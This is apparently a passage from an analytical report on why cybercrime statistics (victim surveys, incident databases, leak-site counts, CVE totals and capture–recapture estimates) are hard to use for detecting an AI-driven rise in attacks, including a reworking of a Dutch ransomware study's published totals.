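Reporting also varies with company size. Owners and managers of small and medium-sized businesses were more likely than other working Australians to report every type of crime. In the Dutch study, the odds of contacting an organisation other than the police were about ten times as high for victims with 10 to 49 employees as for freelancers. Matthijsse and colleagues found no clear link between company size or severity and going to the police, but only 33 victims had done so, too few to rule out a link. Earlier Dutch figures they cite show that medium-sized and large companies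 report ransomware more often than small ones.

The study also shows that what people say they would do is a poor guide to what victims actually do. The researchers showed a realistic ransom note and website to 2,496 entrepreneurs who had never had a ransomware attack, and 92% said they would contact the police, compared with 17.5% of actual victims who did. Victims who didn't contact the police most often said that they had solved the problem themselves or with someone's help (49%), followed by the belief that the police would do nothing (18%).

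Part of this gap may arise because non-victims imagined a worse attack than the typical real one. Among those who gave a figure, 35% of non-victims expected costs of more than €5,000, excluding any ransom, but only 13% of victims had such costs. Non-victims who expected to lose more were also more willing to go to the police. The 92% may therefore be less wrong as a forecast for severe attacks than for ransomware in general, though nobody has tested this on enough severe attacks.

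### What respondents miss, forget or misdate

Victims can report only what they noticed. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggests that smaller firms may monitor their systems less. If so, a firm that buys better monitoring will appear to suffer more attacks. Surveys also miss spyware that victims never find, so detecting it takes other evidence, such as records that police seize from criminals.

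AI could make this problem worse. The share of businesses that noticed phishing fell from 42% to 38% in two years. Attackers may have sent fewer emails, or written more convincing ones that staff did not recognise. In interviews, cyber security staff worried about more convincing emails, because AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to give phishing away. A survey that counts noticed phishing emails could therefore show a fall while phishing becomes more effective.

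One person answers the British survey for each business, normally the most senior person responsible for cyber security. In a firm of five, that may be the owner, who knows everything that happened, but the respondent in a firm of 5,000 may never have heard about an incident at a branch office. The survey's crime figures count "don't know" answers about whether a crime took place as "no", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's technical report.

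In the Australian survey, 987 of the 10,593 respondents did not know or did not answer when asked about any cybercrime in the past year. Voce and Morgan keep them in the denominator and get a prevalence of 45.5%. Leaving them out would raise it to 50%, and if all of them had been victims it would be 55%. Prevalence changed by less than three percentage points over the year, so a modest shift in how people answer when they are unsure could produce a change of that size.

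Non-response is a larger gap in the UK survey. Only 7% of the businesses in the sample completed an interview, or 13% after the department excluded those that were ineligible or had bad contact details. The adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 survey. A low response rate doesn't prove that the results are biased, and the department weights them to match the population by size, sector and region. But weighting can't correct for victims being less willing to talk than other firms of the same kind. If 2% of businesses had a ransomware attack and were half as likely as others to take part, the survey would find about 1%. The ratio between two years would still be roughly right if victims' reluctance stayed the same, but a year of headlines about hacked retailers might well change that reluctance.

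People also tend to remember a dramatic event as more recent than it was, so they may report an attack from 18 months ago as falling within "the past 12 months". If every victim included attacks up to six months too old, a yearly prevalence of 1% would appear as about 1.5%. But people forget minor attacks, which lowers the figure.

Because the surveys ask about the past 12 months, they are slow to register a sudden rise, even if respondents remember everything perfectly. If attacks double in the last three months of the period, the annual total rises by only 25%. The British interviews of late 2025 cover attacks from August 2024 onwards, and the results came out in April 2026.

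The department rewrote its main question on breaches and attacks for the 2023/2024 survey, so the figures are not comparable with those of earlier years. Interviews for that survey began in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, so the longest comparable series starts too late to provide a pre-ChatGPT baseline. Smaller changes to the questions can also affect the figures for rare crimes. In 2025 the department added a check for respondents who named a very low ransom, to make sure they had really experienced ransomware. This probably made the answers more accurate, but it could also account for some of the apparent fall in ransomware crime.

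### False answers about rare crimes

A survey's figures can be too low because victims didn't detect an attack or forgot it, or too high because respondents wrongly answered "yes". For rare crimes, wrong "yes" answers can distort the figures more than missed attacks do. A respondent may mistake a pop-up advertisement for ransomware, press the wrong key, or click through an online questionnaire to collect the reward.

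Let p be the true prevalence, s the share of victims who correctly say yes, and f the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes. The survey will find

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 1% of firms had a ransomware attack and all of them report it in a survey, but 1% of the other firms also report one by mistake. The survey finds a prevalence of 1% + 0.99%, or about 2%, and about half of the firms it counts as victims were not attacked. If the true prevalence then doubles to 2%, the survey finds 2% + 0.98%, or about 3%, which is a rise of only about 50%.

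Missed victims would not have had this effect, because missing a constant share of victims cancels in the ratio, as a constant recorded share does. A constant number of false victims does not cancel. False answers matter little for a common crime. With a true prevalence of 40%, the same 1% error gives a measured prevalence of 40.6%.

False victims also lower the measured reporting rate. If 20% of real victims went to the police and false victims reported nothing, the survey in the example would show a reporting rate of 10%. An analyst who used that rate to scale up police records would estimate twice the true number of attacks.

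*Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, describes this problem and argues that it is even worse for estimates of financial losses. Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal, so the average depends on a few unverified answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, one false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to an estimate for a population of 200 million. These errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to offset an exaggerated one.

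Rare, huge losses can make a survey's estimate of the average loss badly wrong even when every answer is true. Suppose one firm in 10,000 loses £100 million and the rest lose nothing, so the true average is £10,000. A random sample of 2,112 firms has about a 19% chance of including such a firm. The survey would put the average loss at zero about four times out of five and usually at about £47,000 otherwise, so no single survey of this size would come near the true average.

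The British survey stopped publishing average costs in 2026 for much the same reason, and now gives medians and percentiles. The department also advises against using its cost figures to estimate a total for the whole economy. GovAI's estimate of business losses starts from an average in the previous year's survey, which is another reason to treat the estimate as very rough. Counts of attacks have the same weakness. In the earlier survey, 12 answers hit the limit of 999 attacks, so the department raised it to 9,999. Before weighting, one firm giving the new maximum would add about 20 to the average number of crimes per victim, compared with a published average of 19.

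A rough comparison suggests that false or mistaken answers are a serious problem in the Australian survey. Its respondents described about 550 official reports to ReportCyber, counting at most one for each type of crime a person experienced. At the same rate, the country's roughly 20 million adults would make about a million reports a year. That is about twelve times the 84,700 or so that ReportCyber received in the financial year 2024–25, which include reports from businesses. Panel members may be unusually frequent victims, or may have confused ReportCyber with their bank or another agency, and some incidents may count under two types of crime. But the gap is too large to ignore, and anyone who applies the survey's prevalence and reporting rate to the whole country will get far more reports than the official records show.

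### How small a change a survey can detect

Sampling error would limit what surveys can show even if every answer were correct. The UK survey deliberately interviews extra large firms and extra firms in some regions, then weights the answers to restore the balance. This makes its 2,112 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,376, which statisticians call the effective sample size. For two surveys of effective size n, the smallest change from p₁ to p₂ that they would usually detect is roughly

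2.8 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where 2.8 combines the usual 95% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there. Applied to the British figures, with the same effective size in both years, this gives:

| Measure | Prevalence | Would have to rise to | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 48% | 12% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 23% | 23% |
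| Ransomware | 1% | 2.4% | 140% |

Ransomware would have to more than double before the survey could reliably detect the change. Overlooking the weighting and using the full sample of 2,112 would give a threshold of 2.1%, which is little better. The fall in ransomware attacks in the latest survey is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. Based on the less heavily rounded figures for affected firms, the share fell from about 2.6% to 1.3%, with a 95% interval for the drop of 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The much larger Australian sample can detect smaller changes. It showed the share of people whose devices had been locked or disrupted by ransomware rising from 2.5% to 3.1%, over roughly the period when the British figure for firms was falling.

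*Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026), the UK statistics regulator's first review of the survey, calls the figures clear and insightful but finds that they do not show uncertainty clearly enough. It recommends stating margins of error plainly and showing the size of each population next to the size of its sample. Readers would then be less likely to treat a move from 3% to 1% as precise. None of the review's three recommendations addresses undetected attacks or false answers, which margins of error do not include.

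Detecting a modest AI uplift would take a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in ransomware, from 1% to 1.2% of businesses, the UK survey would need an effective sample of about 43,000 each year, which means about 65,000 interviews. At its current response rate, interviewers would have to try to reach about 900,000 of the country's 1.4 million businesses every year. If 1% of non-victims wrongly reported ransomware, the number of interviews needed would nearly double, to more than all 1.4 million businesses could supply at that response rate.

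## Why can recorded incidents rise when attacks do not?

Databases of recorded incidents hold far more cases than a survey can find, and some publish new figures every month. But the share of incidents they record changes as victims get better at finding intruders, new laws require victims to report incidents, and compilers change what they count. Police-recorded violence in England and Wales rose for similar reasons in the 2010s, while the national victimisation survey showed no such increase.

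### Detection

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, and cover only the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A news summary on Fixed Intel gives earlier medians of 146 days in 2015 and 10 in 2023.

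When dwell time falls, incidents enter the data sooner, which alone can raise a year's count. Suppose intrusions begin at a steady rate and victims always notice them after 146 days. If the delay drops to 14 days on 1 January, victims will discover 497 days' worth of intrusions that year, 36% more than usual. The next year's count will return to normal, which will look like a fall. The actual decline in dwell time took years, so its effect on any one year was much smaller. But a single company that installs better monitoring can easily find months of old intrusions at once.

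Victims are also finding a larger share of intrusions themselves. They were the first to spot the intruder in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, compared with 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told the victim in another 34%, and the attackers presumably did in the rest, for example through a ransom note. If the number of victims who heard from someone else had stayed the same, this change would mean 19% more known intrusions. (For every 57 of those victims, the number who found the intruder themselves would have risen from 43 to about 62, bringing the total from 100 to 119.) But the share would also rise if outsiders gave fewer warnings and victims got no better at detecting intrusions.

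A longer dwell time doesn't prove that detection got worse. Kutscher thinks the increase to 14 days probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Mandiant (2026) also points to the mix of cases, which included enough long-hidden intrusions to raise the median. Many of these were in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. Cases of espionage and of North Koreans working undercover as IT staff had a median dwell time of 122 days.

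Measured dwell time can even rise because detection improved, since it covers only the intrusions that someone found. For example, five known intrusions might have lasted 2, 5, 11, 20 and 40 days, with a median of 11. If a new tool uncovers two more that lasted 200 and 300 days, the median rises to 20. The number of recorded incidents has grown by 40% and the median dwell time has nearly doubled, with no change in what attackers do.

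Old intrusions are also hard to date. Kutscher mentions dwell times of nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders continued access to network devices, while companies often keep logs for only 90 days. An analyst who dates such a case by its discovery may count an intrusion from the baseline year in the later year being compared with it.

### Reporting rules

Several governments have made organisations report incidents that they could previously keep to themselves:

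| Rule | In force from | What organisations must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Personal data breaches that put people at risk, within 72 hours |
| US securities disclosure rule | 18 December 2023 | Incidents that matter to investors, within four business days of deciding that they do |
| EU's NIS2 directive | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Significant incidents in important sectors, with a first warning within 24 hours |
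| Australian ransom-payment rule | 30 May 2025 | Ransom payments, within 72 hours |
| US CIRCIA law of 2022 | Date set by CISA's final rule | Substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 |

A new legal duty to report breaches can quickly multiply the number of reports a regulator receives. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017, and about 14,000 between 25 May 2018, when the duty began, and 1 May 2019. Many of these did not involve hackers, because an email sent to the wrong person is also a data breach. Using the first figure as a baseline for cyber attacks would have shown a fourfold rise caused mostly by the change in the law.

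Changes in reporting rules are harder to spot in the data when they take effect at different times in different places. Most EU countries missed the NIS2 deadline and adopted their laws late, on different dates. The EU total may therefore climb gradually as each country's reports begin to arrive, which looks much more like a real increase in attacks than a sudden jump would. CIRCIA will produce a jump in US figures when its reporting duties begin, but that date has moved because CISA postponed its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

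Guidance on how to fill in a form can change a count of incidents. In May 2024, officials at the US securities regulator asked companies to stop using the new heading for incidents the companies had not judged material. Companies can still disclose these incidents under a general heading, so a count of the new heading alone could fall even if companies disclosed just as many incidents overall.

The Australian rule creates a data series with no earlier years for comparison. It also covers victims who paid, whereas leak sites mostly list victims who did not, so combining the two would change both the number and the kind of victims in the data.

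Reporting laws can also give victims a reason to stay silent. *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites*, by the pseudonymous analyst BushidoToken, describes gangs that set their ransom below the GDPR fine a victim might face, which can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The gangs promise to keep quiet so that the victim can avoid telling the regulator. Nobody knows how many victims accept, but those who do are missing from both the regulator's data and the leak sites.

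### Delay

The most recent months in a database usually show fewer incidents because victims discover incidents late and disclose them later, and entering them takes more time. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) counts publicly known incidents from 2008 to 2024, drawn mainly from a commercial database of company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. The count drops sharply in the last quarter of 2024. To see whether the drop was real, the institute checked it against Feedly, a service that uses AI to find cyber attacks in news coverage. Feedly had more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter, compared with about 3,000 a quarter in the institute's own data, and the institute concluded that the drop was due only to delay.

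The institute is very likely right about the drop, but Feedly's number can't fill the gap because the two sources pick up different incidents. The median loss in Feedly's 2024 cases was $28.5 million, 30 times the $950,000 in the institute's cases from the same year. Judging whether 3,500 is high or low would require Feedly's count for an earlier quarter that is already complete. In one chart, the institute joins Feedly's figure to the end of the older series, which produces what looks like a record quarter.

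The usual correction relies on past delays. Let F(d) be the share of eventual records that have normally arrived d quarters after the incidents took place, measured on older quarters that are now complete. If a quarter has C records so far, its estimated final count is

C / F(d)

Here is an invented example, seen from the end of the fourth quarter:

| Quarter | Records so far | Share that has normally arrived | Estimated final count |
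|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 735 | 70% | 1,050 |
| 4 | 440 | 40% | 1,100 |

The raw records fall by 56% over the year, but the corrected ones rise by 10%. The last estimate is the least certain, because each record stands for two and a half incidents. Chance variation in the 440 records could put the final count anywhere between about 1,000 and 1,200, so there may have been no rise. The correction also adds only incidents that will eventually reach the database, so any that are never recorded remain uncounted.

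Dividing a quarter's early count by the share of records that usually arrive in that quarter gives a misleading estimate of the final count when reporting delays change. Suppose a new law makes victims disclose faster, so that 50% of records arrive in the same quarter as the incident instead of 40%. A quarter with a final count of 1,000 will then start with 500 records, and dividing by the old 40% gives 1,250. Faster reporting alone has raised the estimate by 25%. New reporting laws and more capable AI models have arrived in the same few years, so an analyst could mistake this rise for AI uplift.

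### Cyentia's 650% rise

The Cyentia Institute's headline figure is a 650% increase in public incidents over 15 years, from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, but those counts give an increase of about 567%. Elsewhere in the study, the institute calls the change "more than a sixfold increase", so the 650% may be the 2024 count as a percentage of the 2008 count, misreported as growth.

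How much of this rise came from growth in attacks depends on how much the share of incidents that get recorded changed. If the share stayed constant, incidents became 6.7 times as common. If it doubled, they became 3.3 times as common, and if it tripled, 2.2 times. If attacks did not grow at all, the share must have risen to nearly seven times its 2008 level, which is hard to believe for incidents large enough to appear in lawsuits and company filings.

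The institute attributes the early climb in recorded incidents partly to breach disclosure laws, and a plateau from about 2013 to stealthier attackers and to investigators concentrating on state-backed espionage instead of ordinary crime. None of these explanations requires a change in the number of attacks. The institute also notes that public bodies appear in the data unusually often, which it attributes to stricter disclosure duties.

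It points to ransomware and the pandemic as causes of the renewed rise from about 2019. Ransomware certainly did grow, but its growth raises the count both by adding attacks and by increasing the share that victims notice, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment. In the earlier example, victims noticed every ransomware attack and 20% of silent data thefts. If ransomware goes from 10% to 50% of a fixed total of 1,000 intrusions, the number that victims notice rises from 280 to 600.

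The study also estimates that a typical organisation's chance of an incident within a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. This estimate uses the same records, so it isn't independent evidence. It is also too high for organisations in general, because it covers only those with an incident in the database.

The difference between small and large firms is more useful. The chance of a recorded incident more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million, but fell by a third (by half, according to the study's summary) for those above $100 billion. Better recording for all firms would have raised both figures. Either the largest firms really did suffer fewer incidents, or recording improved mainly for small ones, perhaps because leak sites now name companies whose incidents would never have made the news.

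### Duplicates, inventions and growing customer lists

Counting the victims named on leak sites is quick and free, but the data come from criminals who want to look successful. *Claimed Twice* (2026), by the security company Bitdefender, counted 3,014 named victims in the first quarter of 2026, up 15% from 2,616 a year earlier. A new group, 0APT, named 549 of them: 91 within 48 hours in late January and 458 the next month. In April a rival gang broke into 0APT's systems and published its logs. 0APT had been running its site from a mobile phone, and its download links delivered random data instead of stolen files. Without 0APT's claims, the quarter's count was 2,465, down 6% from a year earlier.

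That correction removes a known fake from the 2026 figure but leaves the 2025 figure unchanged. If 5% of the 2025 claims were also fake but undetected, that year's figure should be 2,485, and the fall shrinks to less than 1%.

Duplicates are a smaller problem, at least among the cases that Bitdefender confirmed. In the first half of 2026, it found 49 victims that two groups had both claimed. Even if all 49 second claims had fallen in the first quarter, removing them would have lowered that quarter's total by less than 2%. Bitdefender warns that it chose these cases for study and that they don't show how common duplicates are.

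Deleting every repeat claim about the same victim would be a mistake, because some are separate break-ins at a company that never fixed its security. Others come from a gang that changed its name, or from a gang member who didn't get a share of the ransom and tried to sell the same data again through another group. In 16 of the 49 cases, more than a month passed between the two claims, which makes a second attack more plausible but doesn't prove it.

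The number of names on leak sites also depends on how many victims pay. BushidoToken cites the Avaddon gang, which had named 182 victims on its site by the time it closed in 2021. On closing, it handed over 2,934 decryption keys, reportedly one for each victim, which would mean the site had listed only 6% of them. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 companies in each of two years and names all those that refuse to pay. If the share that refuse rises from 70% to 80%, its site will list 14% more victims in the second year, even though the number of attacks is unchanged and fewer victims paid.

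A security vendor's count of attacks can rise because the vendor has gained customers. A vendor that detects five attacks per customer will report 50,000 attacks when it has 10,000 customers and 65,000 when it has 13,000. Dividing by the number of customers removes this increase, as long as the new customers are attacked as often as the old ones. If the new customers are hospitals, which criminals attack more often than most organizations, attacks per customer will rise too.

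One attack on a supplier can also produce thousands of records. A 2020 ransomware attack on Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software, affected more than 13,000 of its customers, including charities and universities. A database of attacks should contain one record of this, but a database of breach notices may contain one for each customer that reported it. As such attacks become more common, they add more of these extra records. The Cyentia Institute found that, among large organisations, the share of incidents in which attackers came in through a third party had doubled. If 10 of 1,000 attacks in a year hit suppliers with 20 affected clients each, only the clients report those 10, and every other attack is recorded once, there are 1,190 records. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks hit such suppliers, there are 1,380 records, or 16% more.

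### The 2026 surge in software vulnerabilities

In 2026, AI raised the number of recorded software vulnerabilities, a widely quoted security statistic, by finding more flaws that already existed. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and publicly recorded ones receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

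Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that searching for vulnerabilities with AI is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". The timing supports this, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (reported by Greig, 2026, for the news site The Record).

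Researchers can trace far fewer flaws to AI. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists of AI-assisted discoveries and found 1,061, about 3% of the roughly 35,000 entries published in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits 442 entries to Anthropic, or 0.5% of the year's total at that point. These figures are minimums because researchers don't have to disclose AI use. Bressers's "majority" is an informed judgement for which no count exists.

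Some of the new entries are not new flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains that two organisations that publish entries had been adding old records. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, estimates that at least 4,000 of the 48,175 entries for 2025 did not describe distinct vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's total rose from 93,450 to 100,222 in four days in November, which would take more than three weeks at the year's average pace. A large batch of entries or a change in counting method is a more likely explanation than nearly 7,000 new discoveries.

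Most of the flaws that AI found were already in the software, and nobody had recorded them. Recording them does not show that attackers used them. VulnCheck also keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Cornelißen reports 1,363 for 2026, or about 1.4% of the year's new entries. VulnCheck calls this share stable, which is true only within 2026. It was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to Garrity, and 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

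The share is also easy to misread, because it divides the number of flaws first seen under attack in a period by the number published in that period, and many of the attacked flaws were published earlier. In 2025, 884 flaws were first seen under attack and about 48,000 were published, which gives 1.8%. But VulnCheck (2026) found that only 1% of the flaws published in 2025 had been attacked by the end of that year. When publications surge, the share falls at first even if attackers will eventually use the new flaws as often as the old ones.

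And a steady share of a larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 50,000 entries would include 700 and 100,000 would include 1,400. Three lists of exploited vulnerabilities all point upwards in 2026, though by very different amounts:

| List | 2025 | 2026 so far | Full year at the same pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | about 1,570 | +78% |
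| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | about 210 | +67% |
| US government (CISA) | 245 | – | 290–300 | +18% to +22% |

The government projection comes from Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), which also forecast about 66,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026. The actual total passed that figure long before the end of the year, so the projection for exploited flaws may also be too low.

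Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws for VulnCheck in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months. VulnCheck's list reached 1,363 by mid-November, which would mean 868 more in four and a half months, or about 190 a month, up from about 80 in the first half. Attackers may have sped up sharply after June, or the two numbers may count different things.

To allow for delay, Garrity compared flaws at the same age. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. On this measure, early exploitation had not increased by the middle of the year, even though attackers had more flaws available to them. He also found that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. This suggests that attackers became faster, but rapid growth in the number of new flaws would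 have caused some of the fall anyway. It makes a larger share of exploitable flaws recent, which shortens the median even if attackers work no faster.

Attackers had targeted 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI assistance. Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be attacked than others. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and many of the flaws were only a few months old. Google's researchers are more concerned about the period after a flaw is published. They suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published descriptions so they can attack known flaws sooner, rather than to discover new ones.

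Lists of exploited flaws also record only a share of the flaws that attackers use. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, and Garrity links the increase since 2024 to companies that began cataloguing flaws in WordPress add-ons on a large scale. The lists also don't measure the number of incidents, because a flaw adds one entry whether attackers use it against three companies or 3,000.

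## Can overlapping lists of victims reveal the attacks on no list?

An analyst with two incomplete lists of victims can estimate how many victims are on neither. The method is called capture–recapture. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many fish in a later catch carry a mark. Suppose the police know of 60 ransomware victims, and an incident response firm had 40 ransomware clients, of whom 12 also went to the police. The police then know of 12 clients out of 40, or 30%. If they know of the same share of all victims, their 60 cases are 30% of 200. In general,

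estimated total = list A × list B / overlap

which here is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists name 88 different victims between them, so 112 are on neither.

### What the formula assumes

The lists have to be independent, meaning that victims on one list are no more likely or less likely than other victims to be on the other. If the response firm persuades 12 more of its clients to call the police, the police list grows to 72 and the overlap to 24. The formula then gives 72 × 40 / 24 = 120, although there are still 200 victims. Victims on one list can also be less likely than others to be on another. Response firms help some clients negotiate and pay, and clients who pay tend not to appear on leak sites. The overlap between the response firm's list and the leak-site list is then too small, which makes the estimate too high.

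The method also assumes that victims have similar chances of being listed. Suppose there are 100 large victims and 900 small ones. The police know of 60% of the large victims and 10% of the small ones, while the response firm knows of 50% and 10%. The police list has 150 names, the firm's list has 140, and 39 are on both, which gives an estimate of 538 victims instead of 1,000. Estimating large and small victims separately would give the correct totals of 100 and 900. This underestimate arises only when the victims more likely to be on one list are also more likely to be on the other, as large companies usually are.

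The estimate also depends on matching names correctly across the lists. If the police record a company under its legal name and the response firm uses its brand name, the analyst may miss the match. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

Finally, both lists must cover the same set of attacks over the same period, which statisticians call a closed population. If 10 of the response firm's 40 clients were abroad, where the local police could not have recorded them, the right calculation is 60 × 30 / 12 = 150. An attack in December that appears on a leak site in February causes a similar error if the analyst matches the lists one calendar year at a time.

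Even when all these conditions are met, the method counts only victims who had some chance of being listed. In the earlier example of 1,000 intrusions, it could count at most the 600 that victims noticed.

The result also depends on what the lists count. In *Fishing for Phishes* (2007), Rhiannon Weaver and Michael Collins applied the method to two reports of phishing sites over 80 days. One scam can use many web addresses, and each report may list a different one, so matching by address would miss much of the overlap. They grouped web addresses that behaved alike into scams, and separately counted the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that hosted them. The two reports together covered about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks. An analyst who estimated the total number of scams by dividing the recorded scams by 80% instead of 40% would get about half the right answer.

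### Three lists of Dutch ransomware victims

The best-documented use of the method on ransomware is by Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*. They compared three lists of attacks on companies in the Netherlands from 2019 through 2022: police reports, cases handled by the country's leading incident response firm, and victims named on leak sites. They removed attempted attacks and attacks on individuals from the police data, and dropped 30 of the response firm's cases because the victims were abroad. After matching records by company name, size and date, they had 477 different attacks. They classed companies with more than 250 employees as large, those with 51 to 250 as medium, and those with up to 50 as small.

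| Lists that include the attack | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Response firm only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and response firm | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Any list | 57 | 88 | 332 |

(These counts add up to 426 police cases, 55 response cases and 63 leak-site names, while the paper's text has 434, 69 and 61. Removing duplicates could explain the first two differences but not the third.)

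For large companies, the police recorded 48 attacks, the response firm recorded 11 and the leak sites listed 19. The police and response firm lists had 10 attacks in common, so the two-list formula gives a total of 48 × 11 / 10 ≈ 53. That total is impossible because the three lists together already contain 57 different attacks. The police and leak site lists also had 10 in common, which gives 48 × 19 / 10 ≈ 91.

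The two answers differ because the police knew about 10 of the response firm's 11 large clients but only 10 of the 19 large companies on leak sites. Companies that hire a response firm seem more likely to go to the police, perhaps because the firm or an insurer tells them to. The firm's client list is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often the police hear about attacks in general. Leak sites are a better basis because the criminals choose the names, though the sites over-represent victims who refuse to pay.

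The other pairs disagree as well:

| Pair of lists | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and response firm | 53 | 105 | 774 |
| Police and leak sites | 91 | 113 | 1,162 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 70 | 221 | 76 |

The estimate of 76 for small companies is less than a quarter of the 332 attacks already on record. The response firm and the leak sites each listed 23 small companies, and seven were on both lists. Both lists probably draw from small companies with enough money to attract an established ransomware gang and to pay for professional help.

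### How a third list helps

With only two lists, nobody can tell from the data whether the lists are independent. A third list makes it possible to estimate how strongly each pair is linked. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the number of attacks in each row of the table as a sum of terms:

log(count) = u + u_P + u_R + u_L + u_PR + u_PL + u_RL

Here P, R and L stand for the police, the response firm and the leak sites. Each term with a subscript applies only to attacks on every list it names. For example, u_PR applies to attacks that both the police and the response firm knew about, and it is positive if those two lists share more victims than chance would produce. Only u applies to attacks on no list, so the model estimates their number as e^u.

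The model has seven terms and the table has seven rows of observed combinations, so it fits the data exactly. It has no room for an eighth term linking all three lists at once, and must assume that there is none. Under that assumption, the number of attacks on no list is

(all three × P only × R only × L only) / (P and R × P and L × R and L)

For large companies, "R only" is zero, because every large client of the response firm was also on another list. The formula gives 2 × 30 × 0 × 8 / (8 × 8 × 1) = 0, which would mean the lists had missed nothing. For medium companies, the zero is in the denominator, so the estimate is infinite. For small companies, the estimate is about 33,000.

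Empty cells like these are common when the lists are short. Meurs and colleagues deal with them by fitting one model to all three company sizes and dropping some of the possible links between lists. Their preferred model has a link between the police and the response firm that is the same for every company size, and a link between the response firm and the leak sites that can differ by size. It has no direct link between the police and the leak sites. This means that in the model, among response-firm clients of a given size, or among non-clients of that size, the police know of the same share of victims who are on a leak site as of victims who are not.

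### The published totals count the known attacks twice

The paper reports 138 attacks on large companies, 219 on medium ones and 2,705 on small ones, and warns that the last figure is unreliable. All three are too high because the calculation adds the observed attacks to a total that already includes them.

The numbers in the paper's comparison of models are estimated totals, which can be confirmed by hand using one of the simpler models. That model treats the police list as independent of the other two, which is equivalent to merging those two and using the two-list formula. The police knew of 48 large companies, the response firm and the leak sites together had 27, and 18 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 48 × 27 / 18 = 72. The same calculation gives 111 for medium companies and 1,182 for small ones. All three results match the paper's numbers exactly.

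The same comparison lists 81, 131 and 2,373 for the preferred model. But in its main results, the paper labels these the *unobserved* attacks and adds the observed ones again, which gives 81 + 57 = 138 for large companies. Refitting the preferred model to the published counts gives 23.7 unobserved attacks on large companies and a total of 80.7, which matches the paper's "unobserved" figure to one decimal place. The figures for medium and small companies match too.

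| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at least one list | 57 | 88 | 332 |
| On no list (estimated) | 24 | 43 | 2,041 |
| Estimated total | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| Published total | 138 | 219 | 2,705 |
| Share on at least one list | 71% | 67% | 14% |
| Share known to the police | 59% | 57% | 13% |

The correction changes the paper's main finding about underreporting. The abstract says that victims reported 41.4% of attacks on large companies to the police, but that figure is 57 out of 138, the share of attacks on any of the three lists. The police share is 48 out of 138, or 35%, using the published total, and 59% using the corrected total. The police may therefore have heard about most ransomware attacks on large and medium Dutch companies, whereas the abstract suggests they missed most of them.

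The small-company estimate remains unreliable after the correction. The police had 293 cases that appeared on no other list, so the result depends on how many small victims the police missed, and the other lists contain few cases from which to estimate that. Sixteen small companies appeared on leak sites but were not clients of the response firm. The police knew of only one of them and missed the other 15. Taken at face value, that ratio implies 293 × 15 / 1 = 4,395 attacks on no list. If the police had known of two, it would imply 2,051.

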